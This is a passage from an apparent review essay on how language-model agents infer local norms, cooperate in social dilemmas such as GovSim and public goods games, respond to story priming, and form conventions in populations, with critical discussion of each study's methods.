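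Winiarek and colleagues then added a sentence saying that the conversation might contain a repeated local pattern or norm. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 36.8 to 84.2 per cent and Claude Fable 5 from 47.4 to 81.6 per cent, while GPT-5.5 rose from 34.2 to 36.8 per cent. These figures are imprecise because there were only 38 scenarios, and another version of Gemini 3.1 Pro did the marking, although Claude Opus 4.8 gave similar marks. The gains for Gemini and Claude are large enough to suggest that some models can infer a local norm but don't look for one unless told there might be one.

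The newcomer in NormGym learns from its prompt that a norm may apply, that a red cross marks a violation, and that its goal is to work out the norm. The scores therefore measure how well agents do when they know they have something to learn. An agent sent into a real office with only a task to complete might do worse.

The prompt also includes the scoring, in which a violation loses 20 points and each part of the errand earns 10. A newcomer that knows the norm has no reason to break it, so the test measures whether models can learn norms but provides little evidence of whether they would follow one that required a real sacrifice.

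### Learning the norm or copying the neighbours

A newcomer might also avoid violations by copying everything others do, without working out which behaviors matter. To test for this, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its perfect score on six of the norms but did worse on the other two, both of which forbade using a door. In one of these, it inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the pauses.

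The model never named the habit itself as the norm, which is good evidence that it was doing more than copying. The scores are weaker evidence because joint success counts only violations of the real norm, so a newcomer that pointlessly paused after every move could still have finished its errand with a perfect score.

The models' final guesses suggest that they often fail to tell norms from coincidences. When Li and colleagues divided the guesses into individual rules, 43 per cent of Claude Opus 5's rules had no basis in the real norm. In one case, it correctly described a queue that bent to the left, then invented a required exit route and several areas to avoid. These invented rules resemble the many false rules that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner accepted. Claude Opus 5 still got the best score, since taking an unnecessary precaution rarely breaks a norm.

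*Reading the Room* reports much more copying. In this experiment, a small model tries to join two others in discussing difficult exam questions. The two members share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm, such as including a smiley. Otherwise they reply "No response." Individual members also have habits that nobody enforces, like using a particular made-up word. Another model edits the newcomer's messages to fit the group. The better this model was at following the norm, the more often it tended to copy the unenforced habits too.

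The researchers then limited messages to 200 words and gave members habits that used up space, such as opening with a sonnet. A newcomer following only the norms the group enforced would have dropped the sonnet and kept the smiley. Instead, norm-following and accuracy on the exam questions both fell steeply for nearly all the models. Young children also copy pointless actions, but Keupp and colleagues found that they do so less when copying has a downside.

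The two studies used different models, and most of the editing models in *Reading the Room* were smaller than GPT-5.6 Sol, which may explain why they copied more. Models seem to follow a group readily when its behaviour is easy to imitate. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), agents in two arbitrarily named groups repeatedly divided points. All fifteen models stopped favouring their own group after seeing its members treat both groups equally, and favoured the other group after seeing their own group's members do so. Agents can match such behaviour without knowing whether anyone would object if they acted differently.

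### Working out whom the group obeys

Another approach is to build the search for norms into the agent. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) starts from Hadfield and Weingast's idea that groups rely on a shared authority to say what counts as wrong. A newcomer may meet several people who claim that authority, so it has to find out which one the group obeys.

Their test takes place in a farming village called Skymeadow, where agents can pick apples, bananas, peaches, oranges or plums. The newcomer's instructions say that the village does better if everyone picks the same fruit. Each round, one or more chieftains announce what to pick, and villagers criticise anyone who picks the wrong thing. The newcomer, which runs on GPT-4, learns in four steps:

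1. GPT-4 suggests possible actions, such as picking apples.
2. The module asks whether the villagers would criticise each action, and whether each chieftain would.
3. It compares these predictions with what the villagers do, and gives less weight to chieftains whose rulings don't match.
4. The agent chooses an action that the chieftain with the most weight would approve of.

The third step uses a standard method called the weighted majority algorithm. Suppose three chieftains each start with a weight of 1, and each ruling that the villagers' reactions contradict halves that chieftain's weight. If the reactions match the first chieftain's rulings for three rounds and contradict the other two chieftains' rulings each time, the weights become 1, 0.125 and 0.125, and the first chieftain has 80 per cent of the total.

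In the first experiment, a single chieftain called for apples, but the villagers all picked another fruit and criticised anyone who obeyed. With five villagers present, the agent with the module almost entirely stopped picking apples, while an ordinary GPT-4 agent went on picking many. With only one villager, the agent with the module often went on picking apples too. In the second experiment, the villagers obeyed one of several chieftains. The agent with the module picked what that chieftain wanted at least 90 per cent of the time, but the ordinary agent often failed to, especially when few villagers were present to criticise it.

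The newcomer had an easier problem here than in NormGym, because it chose among a few announced rules instead of working out the rule on its own, and villagers sometimes named the chieftain it had disobeyed. GPT-4 is also old, so a current model might need less help. Still, an agent that knows whom the group obeys has a practical advantage. It can adapt as soon as that person announces a new rule, without waiting for someone to be punished. Neither experiment tested this.

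The editing models in *Reading the Room* are a later version of this approach, from a team that again included Hadfield. Newcomers that could only remember earlier debates rarely learned the norm, even when they ran on a Claude Sonnet model. Adding an editing model helped a lot, but unevenly. The most reliable version rewrote each message to resemble the members' messages, without stating a rule, and followed the norm about 61 per cent of the time. A version that first wrote down the rule and then applied it followed the norm 6 to 63 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The first version's success is further evidence that much of the improvement came from copying.

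### Training on other norms

Li and colleagues also tried to train the ability. They divided their norms into 33 for training and 17 for testing, then trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, with about 4 billion parameters, separately on each family. The exercises included picking the norm from a list, choosing a permitted move, and judging whether another agent's move broke the norm.

The model improved considerably at the exercises, even on norms it had not trained on. Its accuracy at judging other agents' moves rose from 53 per cent, close to guessing, to 80 per cent. But in the full test on the 17 new norms, training on this exercise alone left joint success at zero. Combining it with the exercise in choosing moves worked best, raising joint success to 13.7 per cent, or seven of the 51 café episodes (three for each norm).

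After training, the model still hardly changed its guesses when it saw other agents comply or receive a cross. The exercises may not have taught it to learn from watching others, because each was a single question about one moment, with the earlier history supplied, while a newcomer has to keep revising its own guess over 200 steps. A larger model might also have gained more from the same training, since this one could complete only about a quarter of its errands before training, even if violations are ignored.

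## Do language models cooperate in games, and do stories change what they do?

A newcomer in NormGym that has worked out the norm gains nothing by breaking it, but in a social dilemma an agent can know what is best for the group and still earn more by doing something else. Researchers have had groups of language-model agents play such games to see whether they cooperate, and in one experiment gave them a story first.

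### Five fishers and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish the same lake, which holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, a mayor announces every agent's catch, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses for good. Each agent has instructions to earn as much as it can over many months.

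If every agent takes 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100 each time, so each agent can catch 120 tons in a year. If they empty the lake in the first month, they get an average of 20 tons each and nothing afterwards. Even a selfish agent should therefore want the lake to survive, although it would do better if it took a little extra while the others held back.

Most of the models failed to sustain the fishery. Groups of GPT-4o or GPT-4-turbo agents kept fish in the lake for the full twelve months in all five runs, Claude 3 Opus in three, Qwen-110B in two and GPT-4 in one. The other models never did, and most of them emptied the lake in the first month. Doing so left each agent with a sixth of what it could have earned, so these models were probably failing to think ahead rather than free-riding skilfully.

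When Piatti and colleagues stopped the four best models from talking, overuse rose by 22 per cent. The agents had mostly used conversation to negotiate limits and share information, and only about 1 per cent of what they said was punishment or excuses. Talking was not always enough to control a newcomer that sought only its own profit. When one joined after three months, GPT-4o's survival rate across the fishery and two similar scenarios fell from 53 to 33 per cent, though in some runs the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take smaller catches.

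The researchers also tried the question that people use to judge fishing hooks, "What if everybody did that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone caught more than a certain amount, the fish population would shrink. With this sentence, groups survived four months longer on average. Groups of Claude 3 Haiku or Llama-3-70B agents went from always letting the fish population collapse to always preventing it.

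But the sentence also told the agents the sustainable limit. Models that were bad at calculating this limit in a separate test tended to lose their lakes early, so the number alone may have helped. Giving some agents the limit without mentioning what everyone else does would show how much the moral question adds.

### The same sums with different stories

GovSim's two other scenarios use the same arithmetic as the fishery but involve sheep on a shared pasture and factories on a river. GPT-4-turbo saved the fishery in every run but never the pasture. Claude 3 Opus saved the pasture in four of five runs but never the river. Piatti and colleagues suggest that fishing is easier because an agent has to track only fish, rather than both sheep and grass.

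Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, confirmed the main fishery results, then reversed the scenario so that five housemates had to take out the trash before the house became unliveable. The researchers describe the two scenarios' rules as mathematically equivalent. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month but kept the house liveable for all twelve months. Both Llama 3 models, whose fishery had collapsed after two months, also kept the house liveable for all twelve. The housemates also discussed taking turns, which the fishers never did.

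Curvo and colleagues offer two explanations. The agents may try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain, as people often do, or they may have learned from their training text that people share household chores. The talk of taking turns favours the second explanation, which also fits Leibo and colleagues' theory that an agent asks what someone like it would do in this kind of situation. Either way, changing the setting often affected cooperation more than changing the model did. Results from one game may therefore be a poor guide to another with the same payoffs.

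Curvo and colleagues also tested mixed groups of models in the fishery. When one GPT-4o-mini agent fished with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished at first but cut its catch after the others proposed a limit, and the fish stock survived. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, the stock survived in one of three runs. The GPT-4o-mini agents again cut back after the first discussion, but by then they had often taken too much.

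### Reasoning and free-riding

Better reasoning helps in GovSim because an agent has to see that the lake will run out of fish, but it could reduce cooperation in a public goods game, where a player who works out her own interest finds that she earns more by withholding her contribution. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Corrupted by Reasoning* with groups of seven copies of the same model, comparing ordinary models with reasoning models, which produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

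Each agent received 20 tokens in each of 15 rounds, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6. Before contributing, the agent chose one of two groups, each with its own pool. Only one group allowed sanctions, which let a member spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. The prompts did not give the agents a goal.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer | Chose the group with sanctions |
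|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which all contributed less on average than the ordinary models. One o1-mini agent wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Groups of o1-mini agents ended up with 39.8 tokens per agent per round, about what they would have had if nobody had contributed. Groups of Llama agents ended up with 46.8.

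The title *Corrupted by Reasoning* overstates these results. When o3-mini reasoned for longer, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, although outright free-riding also became more common. The high reasoning setting and o1-preview each had only one run. The ordinary and reasoning models also differed in training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

People who played a similar game in 2006 contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and by the end 93 per cent of them had chosen the group with sanctions. They punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. Llama therefore matched people's contributions without relying mainly on punishment. Rewards may not be enough against a determined free-rider, but a group of identical cooperative models would never include one.

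Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues repeated the test on Llama and o1-mini with different game settings and with a prompt that presented the game as a narrative. The pattern stayed largely the same, with Llama cooperating and o1-mini defecting.

### Making cooperation pay

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas. In its prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect (choose not to cooperate). If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other player earns nothing. The other games were a three-player public goods game, a trust game between an investor and a partner, and a game in which two players gain by slightly undercutting each other's price.

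In single-round games with no added rules, the recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. The much older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Some of this cooperation came from confusion, since GPT-4o sometimes worked out that defecting had the higher payoff and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points, and defecting is the correct way to do that in a single round. The results show what happens when a user gives a capable agent a selfish goal and nothing in its surroundings makes cooperation worthwhile. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave no such instruction, so comparing the two studies doesn't show that newer models are more selfish by default.

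The researchers then added mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile. They scaled the payoffs so that players earn 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | One round with no further rules | 0.07 |
| Reputation, detailed | New partners each round; players see a partner's record and the records of those the partner met | 0.23 |
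| Reputation, simple | New partners each round; players see only a partner's own record | 0.32 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again and remember recent rounds | 0.59 |
| Mediation | Players can let a third party choose for them, under a plan they know in advance | 0.70 |
| Contracts | Players can agree to pay each other depending on what they do | 0.80 |

Repetition encourages cooperation because a partner can retaliate against defection. The game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each round, so it lasted five rounds on average. Against a partner who cooperates until someone defects and then always defects, a player who always cooperates can expect 10 points. A player who always defects can expect 3 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other four, or 7 in total.

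A contract can remove the temptation to defect. If both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 2 points, the defector keeps only 1 of the 3 points from defecting, and the cooperator receives 2 instead of nothing. Cooperating then earns 2 points whatever the other player does, and defecting earns 1. In CoopEval, the agents proposed the contracts themselves and voted on them, and one good proposal was often enough for the whole group.

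Reputation, the mechanism most like everyday social norms, worked least well. It requires players to decide how to treat a partner based on how that partner has treated others. The models were less willing to cooperate with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. Extra information about the partner's past partners reduced cooperation further, as did a longer history. *The Memory Curse* (2026) similarly reports that longer recall reduces cooperation between language-model agents.

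Another language model sorted the agents' explanations into fifteen kinds of reason. Most agents cited their own payoff or the best reply to the other players' strategies, and they almost never mentioned conforming to a social norm. The high scores for contracts and mediation are therefore good evidence that models can recognise when cooperation benefits them, but little evidence that they understand norms. This may not matter to a designer who can enforce contracts, but many everyday norms cover matters that nobody would write a contract about.

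### Pubs, strikes and villages

The agents in CoopEval saw the payoffs as numbers. People usually have to work out for themselves that they are in a social dilemma, and a 2024 contest asked AI agents to do the same in Concordia, a text simulation where agents say what they want to do and a game master decides what happens. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*.

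The contest had five kinds of setting: friends chose which pub to go to, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to join a strike, two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and reality show contestants played small games after discussing them. Twenty-five teams wrote agents without knowing the details of the final scenarios. As in Melting Pot, an agent was sometimes in the minority among strangers and sometimes in the majority.

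The agents scored 0.43 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five did significantly better than a simple agent designed to act rationally. Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the skills it seemed to require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in settings where agents had to persuade others, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. The weakest agents were especially poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour, which human groups do through sanctions.

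Every team had to use Gemma 2 9B, a small model even then, which sometimes produced irrelevant text. Several teams also reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios, so they may have tuned their agents too closely to those. The scores therefore don't tell us much about what current models can do. It is still worth testing whether newer models have the same difficulty with persuasion and enforcement, because games in which players only choose a number of tokens can't reveal it.

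### A bedtime story before the game

Smith and colleagues, who studied storytelling among the Agta, suggested having some people hear a cooperative story before they play a game. In *The Power of Stories*, Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with language models. They used narrative priming, which means giving an agent a story before it acts to see whether its behaviour changes.

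All the agents ran on Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024. Groups of four played five rounds of the game with forty tokens, and groups of 16 and 32 played under the same rules. After each round, every agent saw its own earnings and the group's total contribution. The prompt said that the agent's behaviour "is influenced by the following bedtime story" and that its mother had read it the story every night.

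Eight of the stories were about cooperation, and their summaries were usually 200 to 325 tokens long. The four controls were no instruction, an instruction to maximise one's own reward, and two nonsense stories, one about a carrot and one about a plumber. The researchers ran 100 games for each story, giving every agent in a game the same story. In a separate test, they replaced one agent in a group of four with a program that never contributed, and scored only the other three. They also ran 400 games in which each of four agents received a random story.

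| Story or instruction | Tokens contributed, 4 agents | 16 agents | 32 agents | 3 agents and a free-rider | Earnings in mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old man and his sons | 96% | 98% | 97% | 61% | 63.6 |
| Turnip | 95% | 99% | 98% | 66% | 65.2 |
| Spoons | 91% | 97% | 96% | 72% | 64.4 |
| Teamwork | 91% | 94% | 96% | 55% | 67.1 |
| Musketeers | 85% | 90% | 88% | 58% | 65.5 |
| Peacemaker | 84% | 95% | 90% | 58% | 66.3 |
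| Soup | 77% | 82% | 79% | 60% | 68.2 |
| Odyssey | 71% | 78% | 73% | 55% | 68.2 |
| Nonsense, plumber | 72% | 78% | 75% | 60% | 68.4 |
| Nonsense, carrot | 66% | 70% | 68% | 60% | 70.7 |
| No instruction | 55% | 53% | 54% | 49% | 73.8 |
| Maximise own reward | 48% | 38% | 51% | 50% | 90.9 |

When all four agents had the same cooperative story, they contributed an average of 86 per cent of their tokens, compared with 55 per cent when they had no instruction. But the nonsense stories also raised contributions, to an average of 69 per cent, so nearly half the increase did not depend on a cooperative theme. The *Odyssey*, one of the cooperative stories, raised contributions no more than the nonsense story about a plumber. Perhaps any bedtime story from a loving mother leads the model to play a character who is kind to others.

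Larger groups did not weaken the effect, though they should have increased the incentive to free-ride. A contributor gets back 37.5 per cent of each token in a group of four, but only about 9 per cent in a group of 16 and 5 per cent in a group of 32. Agents with cooperative stories contributed slightly more in the larger groups. Even the agents told to maximise their own reward contributed about half their tokens, which suggests that Llama's contributions were not closely based on the returns.

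A single free-rider removed most of the benefit of a cooperative story. The other three agents contributed 61 per cent on average with a cooperative story and 60 per cent with a nonsense one. They could see that the total was lower than it should have been, and they gave less in response. The behaviour of other agents therefore mattered more than the story's theme, as Bicchieri's account would predict for people whose cooperation depends on what they expect from others.

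### Why selfish agents earned most in mixed groups

In the mixed groups, agents told to maximise their own reward earned 90.9 tokens over five rounds, while those with cooperative stories earned between 63.6 and 68.2. Großmann and colleagues conclude that giving agents different stories reverses the effect of a shared story and that cooperation declines. The earnings don't support these conclusions, because under the game's rules, whoever contributes less always earns more than the others in the same group.

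Every member receives an equal share of the pool, so two members' earnings can differ only by the tokens they kept. If one agent contributes 40 tokens over the five rounds and another contributes 10, the second finishes exactly 30 tokens ahead, whatever led them to contribute those amounts. A story that makes an agent more generous will lower its earnings relative to the other members', so earning less than them can be a sign that the story worked.

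The mixed groups' contributions can be estimated from their earnings, because each contributed token adds half a token to the group's total. An agent receives 50 tokens over five rounds, so average earnings equal 50 plus half the average contribution. The twelve figures in the last column average 69.4. If each story came up about equally often, this implies that agents contributed about 39 of their 50 tokens, or 77 per cent. Groups of four in which everyone had the same story contributed 78 per cent on average across the same twelve conditions. Mixing the stories therefore seems to have barely changed overall cooperation.

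Comparing whole groups gives a better measure of a story's benefit. Four agents that all had the story of the old man and his sons would have earned about 74 tokens each, while four that were all told to maximise their own reward would have earned about 62. The selfish agents did well in mixed groups because they had generous partners. Anyone who deploys cooperative agents among strangers runs the risk that selfish agents will take advantage of them, whether a story or something else made them generous.

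Großmann and colleagues presented an extended version of the study at a conference in October 2025. Four agents played ten rounds, and each belonged to one pool shared by the whole group and another shared with one other agent. Shared cooperative stories again raised contributions, and the self-interested agents again earned most in mixed groups. The researchers ran only ten games for each shared story.

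Großmann and colleagues also found that agents with cooperative stories put most of their tokens into the large pool. All the pools multiplied contributions by 1.5, so a token produced the same total in any pool. But a contributor got back 75 per cent of a token put into a small pool and only 37.5 per cent of one put into the large pool. The agents therefore gave up more of their own earnings without increasing the total, perhaps because the large pool looked like the more communal choice.

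### Was it the story?

The simplest explanation is that the stories worked as instructions. They are full of words about teamwork, and the prompt told the agent that the story influenced its behaviour. In a preliminary test that kept the cooperative vocabulary but removed the narrative, contributions still rose, though apparently by less than with the full story. Stories about looking after oneself had much the same effect as telling the agent to maximise its reward.

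Length and cheerfulness are less likely explanations, because the story of the old man and his sons was the shortest and the only one with a slightly negative tone, yet produced the highest contributions in groups of four. Resemblance to the game also seems a less likely explanation, because "Soup", about people pooling what they have, resembles the game most closely but ranked second to last among the cooperative stories. The nonsense stories are imperfect controls. The later version of the paper lists "Curiosity & self-reward" as the theme of the one about the carrot, and that theme could itself have discouraged contributions.

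Llama may also have recognised the game. Public goods experiments are common in textbooks and research papers, which usually explain that cooperation is best for the group. Tewolde and colleagues suspected something similar when their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, the most famous of their four games. Recognising the game can't by itself explain why some stories worked better than others, since the game was always the same. But a model that recognised both the game and the theme of the story could have inferred what the experimenters expected and acted accordingly.

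The remaining possibility is that the agents drew a lesson from the plot and applied it to the game. This is plausible, since language models can often find a story's moral, but the results can be explained without it. Großmann and colleagues do not regard the results as evidence of human-like priming, and they think statistical patterns in the training data probably explain the agents' choices. They also point out that anyone who just wants agents to cooperate could tell them to.

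A story in which teamwork fails would help separate these explanations. The villagers could pool their food, as in "Soup", and then starve because one of them steals it. Agents that respond to the vocabulary should still contribute generously, while agents that follow the plot should become more careful. Experimenters could also shuffle the sentences of a cooperative story, replace it with a one-line moral, or tell it without any words about sharing and unity. They should test each version with and without the sentence that says the story influences the agent.

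Researchers could disguise the game to test whether models are recognizing it. *The Memory Curse* labels the choices "A0" and "A1" instead of "cooperate" and "defect", and *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) multiplies all the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma while keeping its structure. GovSim's lake and Curvo and colleagues' shared house disguise the game more, but these settings have their own associations, so an experiment would need several of them. It would also need several models, including current ones, because all the evidence on story priming here comes from Llama 3.1 70B.

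None of these controls would test whether it matters that agents know the others have heard the same story, as listeners in an Agta camp do. Großmann and colleagues describe giving each agent its own story without telling it what the others had received, so agents could only infer this from how much the group contributed. Experimenters could give every agent the same story and tell only half the groups that everyone has it. If shared stories help agents coordinate, the groups that were told should contribute more from the first round, before any agent has seen what the others do.

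## Do norms arise in populations of language models?

Each of the Indian sharecropping villages settled on its own way of dividing the harvest. Researchers test whether language models do anything similar by letting a group of them interact many times and observing what the group settles on.

Researchers first need a way to recognise a norm. Bicchieri defines norms by people's beliefs about each other, and it is hard to tell whether a language model has such beliefs. Anagnou and Salge therefore look only at what the group does, an approach they take from animal research.

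### Three tests for a norm

They propose three tests, which work for people, animals and machines:

1. Does behaviour converge? If members go on behaving differently from one another, there is nothing to explain.
2. Does the convergence depend on members rewarding or punishing each other? Animals in a dry landscape all drink at the same waterhole, but they would do so even if none of them reacted to where the others drank. An experimenter can take away the members' means of reward and punishment and see whether the shared behaviour disappears. If it persists, it still counts as long as the same group once enforced it.
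3. Do repeated runs settle on different outcomes? Trading firms race to react to price changes, and each loses money when a rival is faster. Between Chicago and New York, a new cable cut the round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. Every market of this design ends in the same race, so trading at top speed isn't a norm. Driving on the left is different, because a country could equally have settled on the right.

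The second test assumes that agents have a stake, meaning something that others can threaten and the agents change their behaviour to protect. A language model's stake may come from its prompt, such as an instruction to earn points, in which case it lasts only as long as the prompt. If it comes from training, Anagnou and Salge call it an emulated stake. For example, the model acts as if it cared about fitting in because the people who wrote its training text did, or about pleasing users because developers rewarded it for that. The term doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

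Emulated stakes probably matter most outside the laboratory. A firm might tell its purchasing agent only to "get a good deal", without assigning points to anything, and the agent's training would then largely determine what it treats as important.

### Agreeing on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents each choose one of ten letters. If the letters match, both gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent sees its last five interactions, but nobody tells it that it belongs to a group.

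Two agents choosing at random from ten letters match one time in ten. A match earns each agent 100 points and a mismatch loses each 50, so random choice loses 35 points on average. An agent does best by picking the letter it expects its partner to pick. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of two Llama 3 models all agreed on a letter within about 15 rounds, while groups of the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed.

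Different runs settled on different letters, but some letters won much more often than others, even when the models had no initial preference. The researchers traced this collective bias in a simpler game with only the letters Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, too close to even to count as a preference. By its third interaction it chose M 56.3 per cent of the time, because it responded differently to histories that were identical except that the letters were swapped. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match its partner either time, went back to M 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Each extra M then entered a partner's memory and made M more likely again, so testing one agent with an empty memory would not have revealed the bias.

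The researchers also added agents that always used the losing letter, to see how many it took to convert everyone else. In comparable experiments with people, it took about 25 per cent of the group. With language models, it took from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter.

Anagnou and Salge conclude that the shared letter passes all three tests, but passes the third only weakly because of the collective bias. In Bicchieri's terms it is a convention rather than a social norm, since no agent gains by breaking it. The "punishment" for a mismatch is also automatic and affects both players equally.

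Their verdict on the second test relies on the rules of the game, not on runs without points, and there is some reason to think that models would converge without points too. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) describes work by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, who showed a model its peers' opinions and found that it adopted a given opinion with probability

P = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is that opinion's lead over the alternative, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 60 per cent of the group hold an opinion and 40 per cent don't, m is 0.2. An agent then adopts the opinion with probability 0.69 if β is 2, so the majority grows, but with probability only 0.55 if β is 0.5, so the majority shrinks. Groups therefore reach consensus only if β is above 1, and β can fall below that as the group gets larger. These agents had no incentive to agree. If the naming game's agents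 would also converge without points, the shared letter would fail the second test.

### When the outcome stops varying

The same group of researchers then varied the population size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025). They used pairs of words such as "her" and "his". With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers extracted each model's choice probabilities for every possible memory, so they could simulate thousands of agents without running the model each time.

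The same word won more often in larger populations. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63 per cent to 72, 98 and 100 per cent as the population grew. A few lucky matches early on can make the less favoured word win in a small group, but in a large one they average out. The population size at which the outcome became fixed ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

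Above that size, the convention fails Anagnou and Salge's third test, although the agents follow the same rules as before. The test seems too strict in some cases, because it doesn't count an alternative that groups never reach from similar starting points. Flint and colleagues calculate that the losing word is sometimes stable too, so a large population that adopted it would keep it. If a committed minority moved a population to that word, and the population kept using it after the minority left, the population would seem to have changed its convention.

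Barrie and Törnberg objected in 2025 that the original naming-game results could reflect data leakage, meaning that the models had already read about such games in their training text. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that leakage is an important problem for the field but deny that it explains their main findings. Recognising the game might well help agents to converge, but it is less clear how this would lead them to a particular one of ten arbitrary letters, or why a group would settle on a word that its members individually disfavoured, as some populations in the original study did.

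### Generosity over ten generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) uses a donor game, in which every agent has a reason to free-ride, unlike in the naming game. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, half of them are donors and may give some of their units to a partner, who receives double the amount given. The same two agents never meet again, so a donor can gain from giving only if others treat it better for having given. Each donor sees what its partner last gave, what that partner's previous partner had given, and so on, up to three steps back.

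If nobody gives, everyone finishes with 10 units. If every donor gives everything, the average holding is 15 units after the first round and then doubles every round, reaching 30,720. After each game, the half of the agents with the most units survives, and new agents write their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. This continues for ten generations.

Average wealth rose over the generations in groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell slightly in groups of GPT-4o agents, while several groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents improved and then crashed. The agents' strategies also changed. One Claude agent in the first generation opened by giving 40 per cent of its units, while one in the tenth opened by giving 62 per cent. The later agent's rules implied giving about 25 per cent to a partner who had just given nothing and up to 89 per cent to a very generous one. In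 a similar pair of GPT-4o examples, the opening gift fell from 20 to 6 per cent.

Agents could also give up some of their own units to destroy twice as many of a partner's. Claude agents did this in 0.06 per cent of encounters and became somewhat richer than they did without the option. Gemini agents did it in 14 per cent and became much poorer.

The experiment comes closer to the second test than the naming game does. When donors could see only one step back in the record, cooperation grew less in the Claude groups and no longer grew at all in the Gemini groups. We would expect this if agents had been holding each other to a standard, but they may also just have used the longer record to learn how generous the group was.

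The outcomes also varied, as the third test requires. Two of the five Claude groups never became cooperative. Their average gifts in the first generation were 44 and 47 per cent, compared with 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the three groups that did. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group needs a certain amount of initial generosity to become cooperative. But even if initial generosity had no effect, there would be a one in ten chance that the two groups that failed were also the two that gave least at the start.

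Another possible explanation, which doesn't involve norms, is that Claude tends to make a strategy more generous whenever it rewrites one, and GPT-4o less so. Cooperation would then rise or fall over the generations even if generous agents were no more likely to survive. Vallinder and Hughes raised this possibility but could not rule it out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses it in a different setting by adding a condition in which agents reproduce without selection.

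### Punishing the punishers

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated metanorms, which are norms of punishing those who fail to punish. *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) adapts his game for seven GPT-4 agents. Each agent either takes a test honestly for about 50 points or cheats for about 30 more. Everyone then sees who cheated, and during a discussion any agent can give up 20 points to take 90 from another. Cheating therefore raises an agent's score on average only if it leads to fewer than one punishment for every three offences.

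The paper's abstract reports that metanorms emerged, but the cases it describes are closer to the opposite. In ten discussions, the researchers told every agent that it was bold and vengeful. In two of these, nearly everyone cheated, and the agents turned against those who punished cheating because they saw the punishers as disrupting order. In two others, a cheater retaliated against an honest agent for punishing a fellow cheater. The agents' enforcement protected cheating, which is consistent with Boyd and Richerson's argument about punishment.

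Horiguchi and colleagues also let short written personalities evolve over 40 generations. Cheaters soon disappeared in two of five trials, but in another, many members of the group went on cheating. The trials may have differed because each began with randomly generated personalities. The researchers did not repeat the game without the option to punish, so they can't say whether punishment got rid of the cheaters.

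### Agreeing to be right or to be accepted

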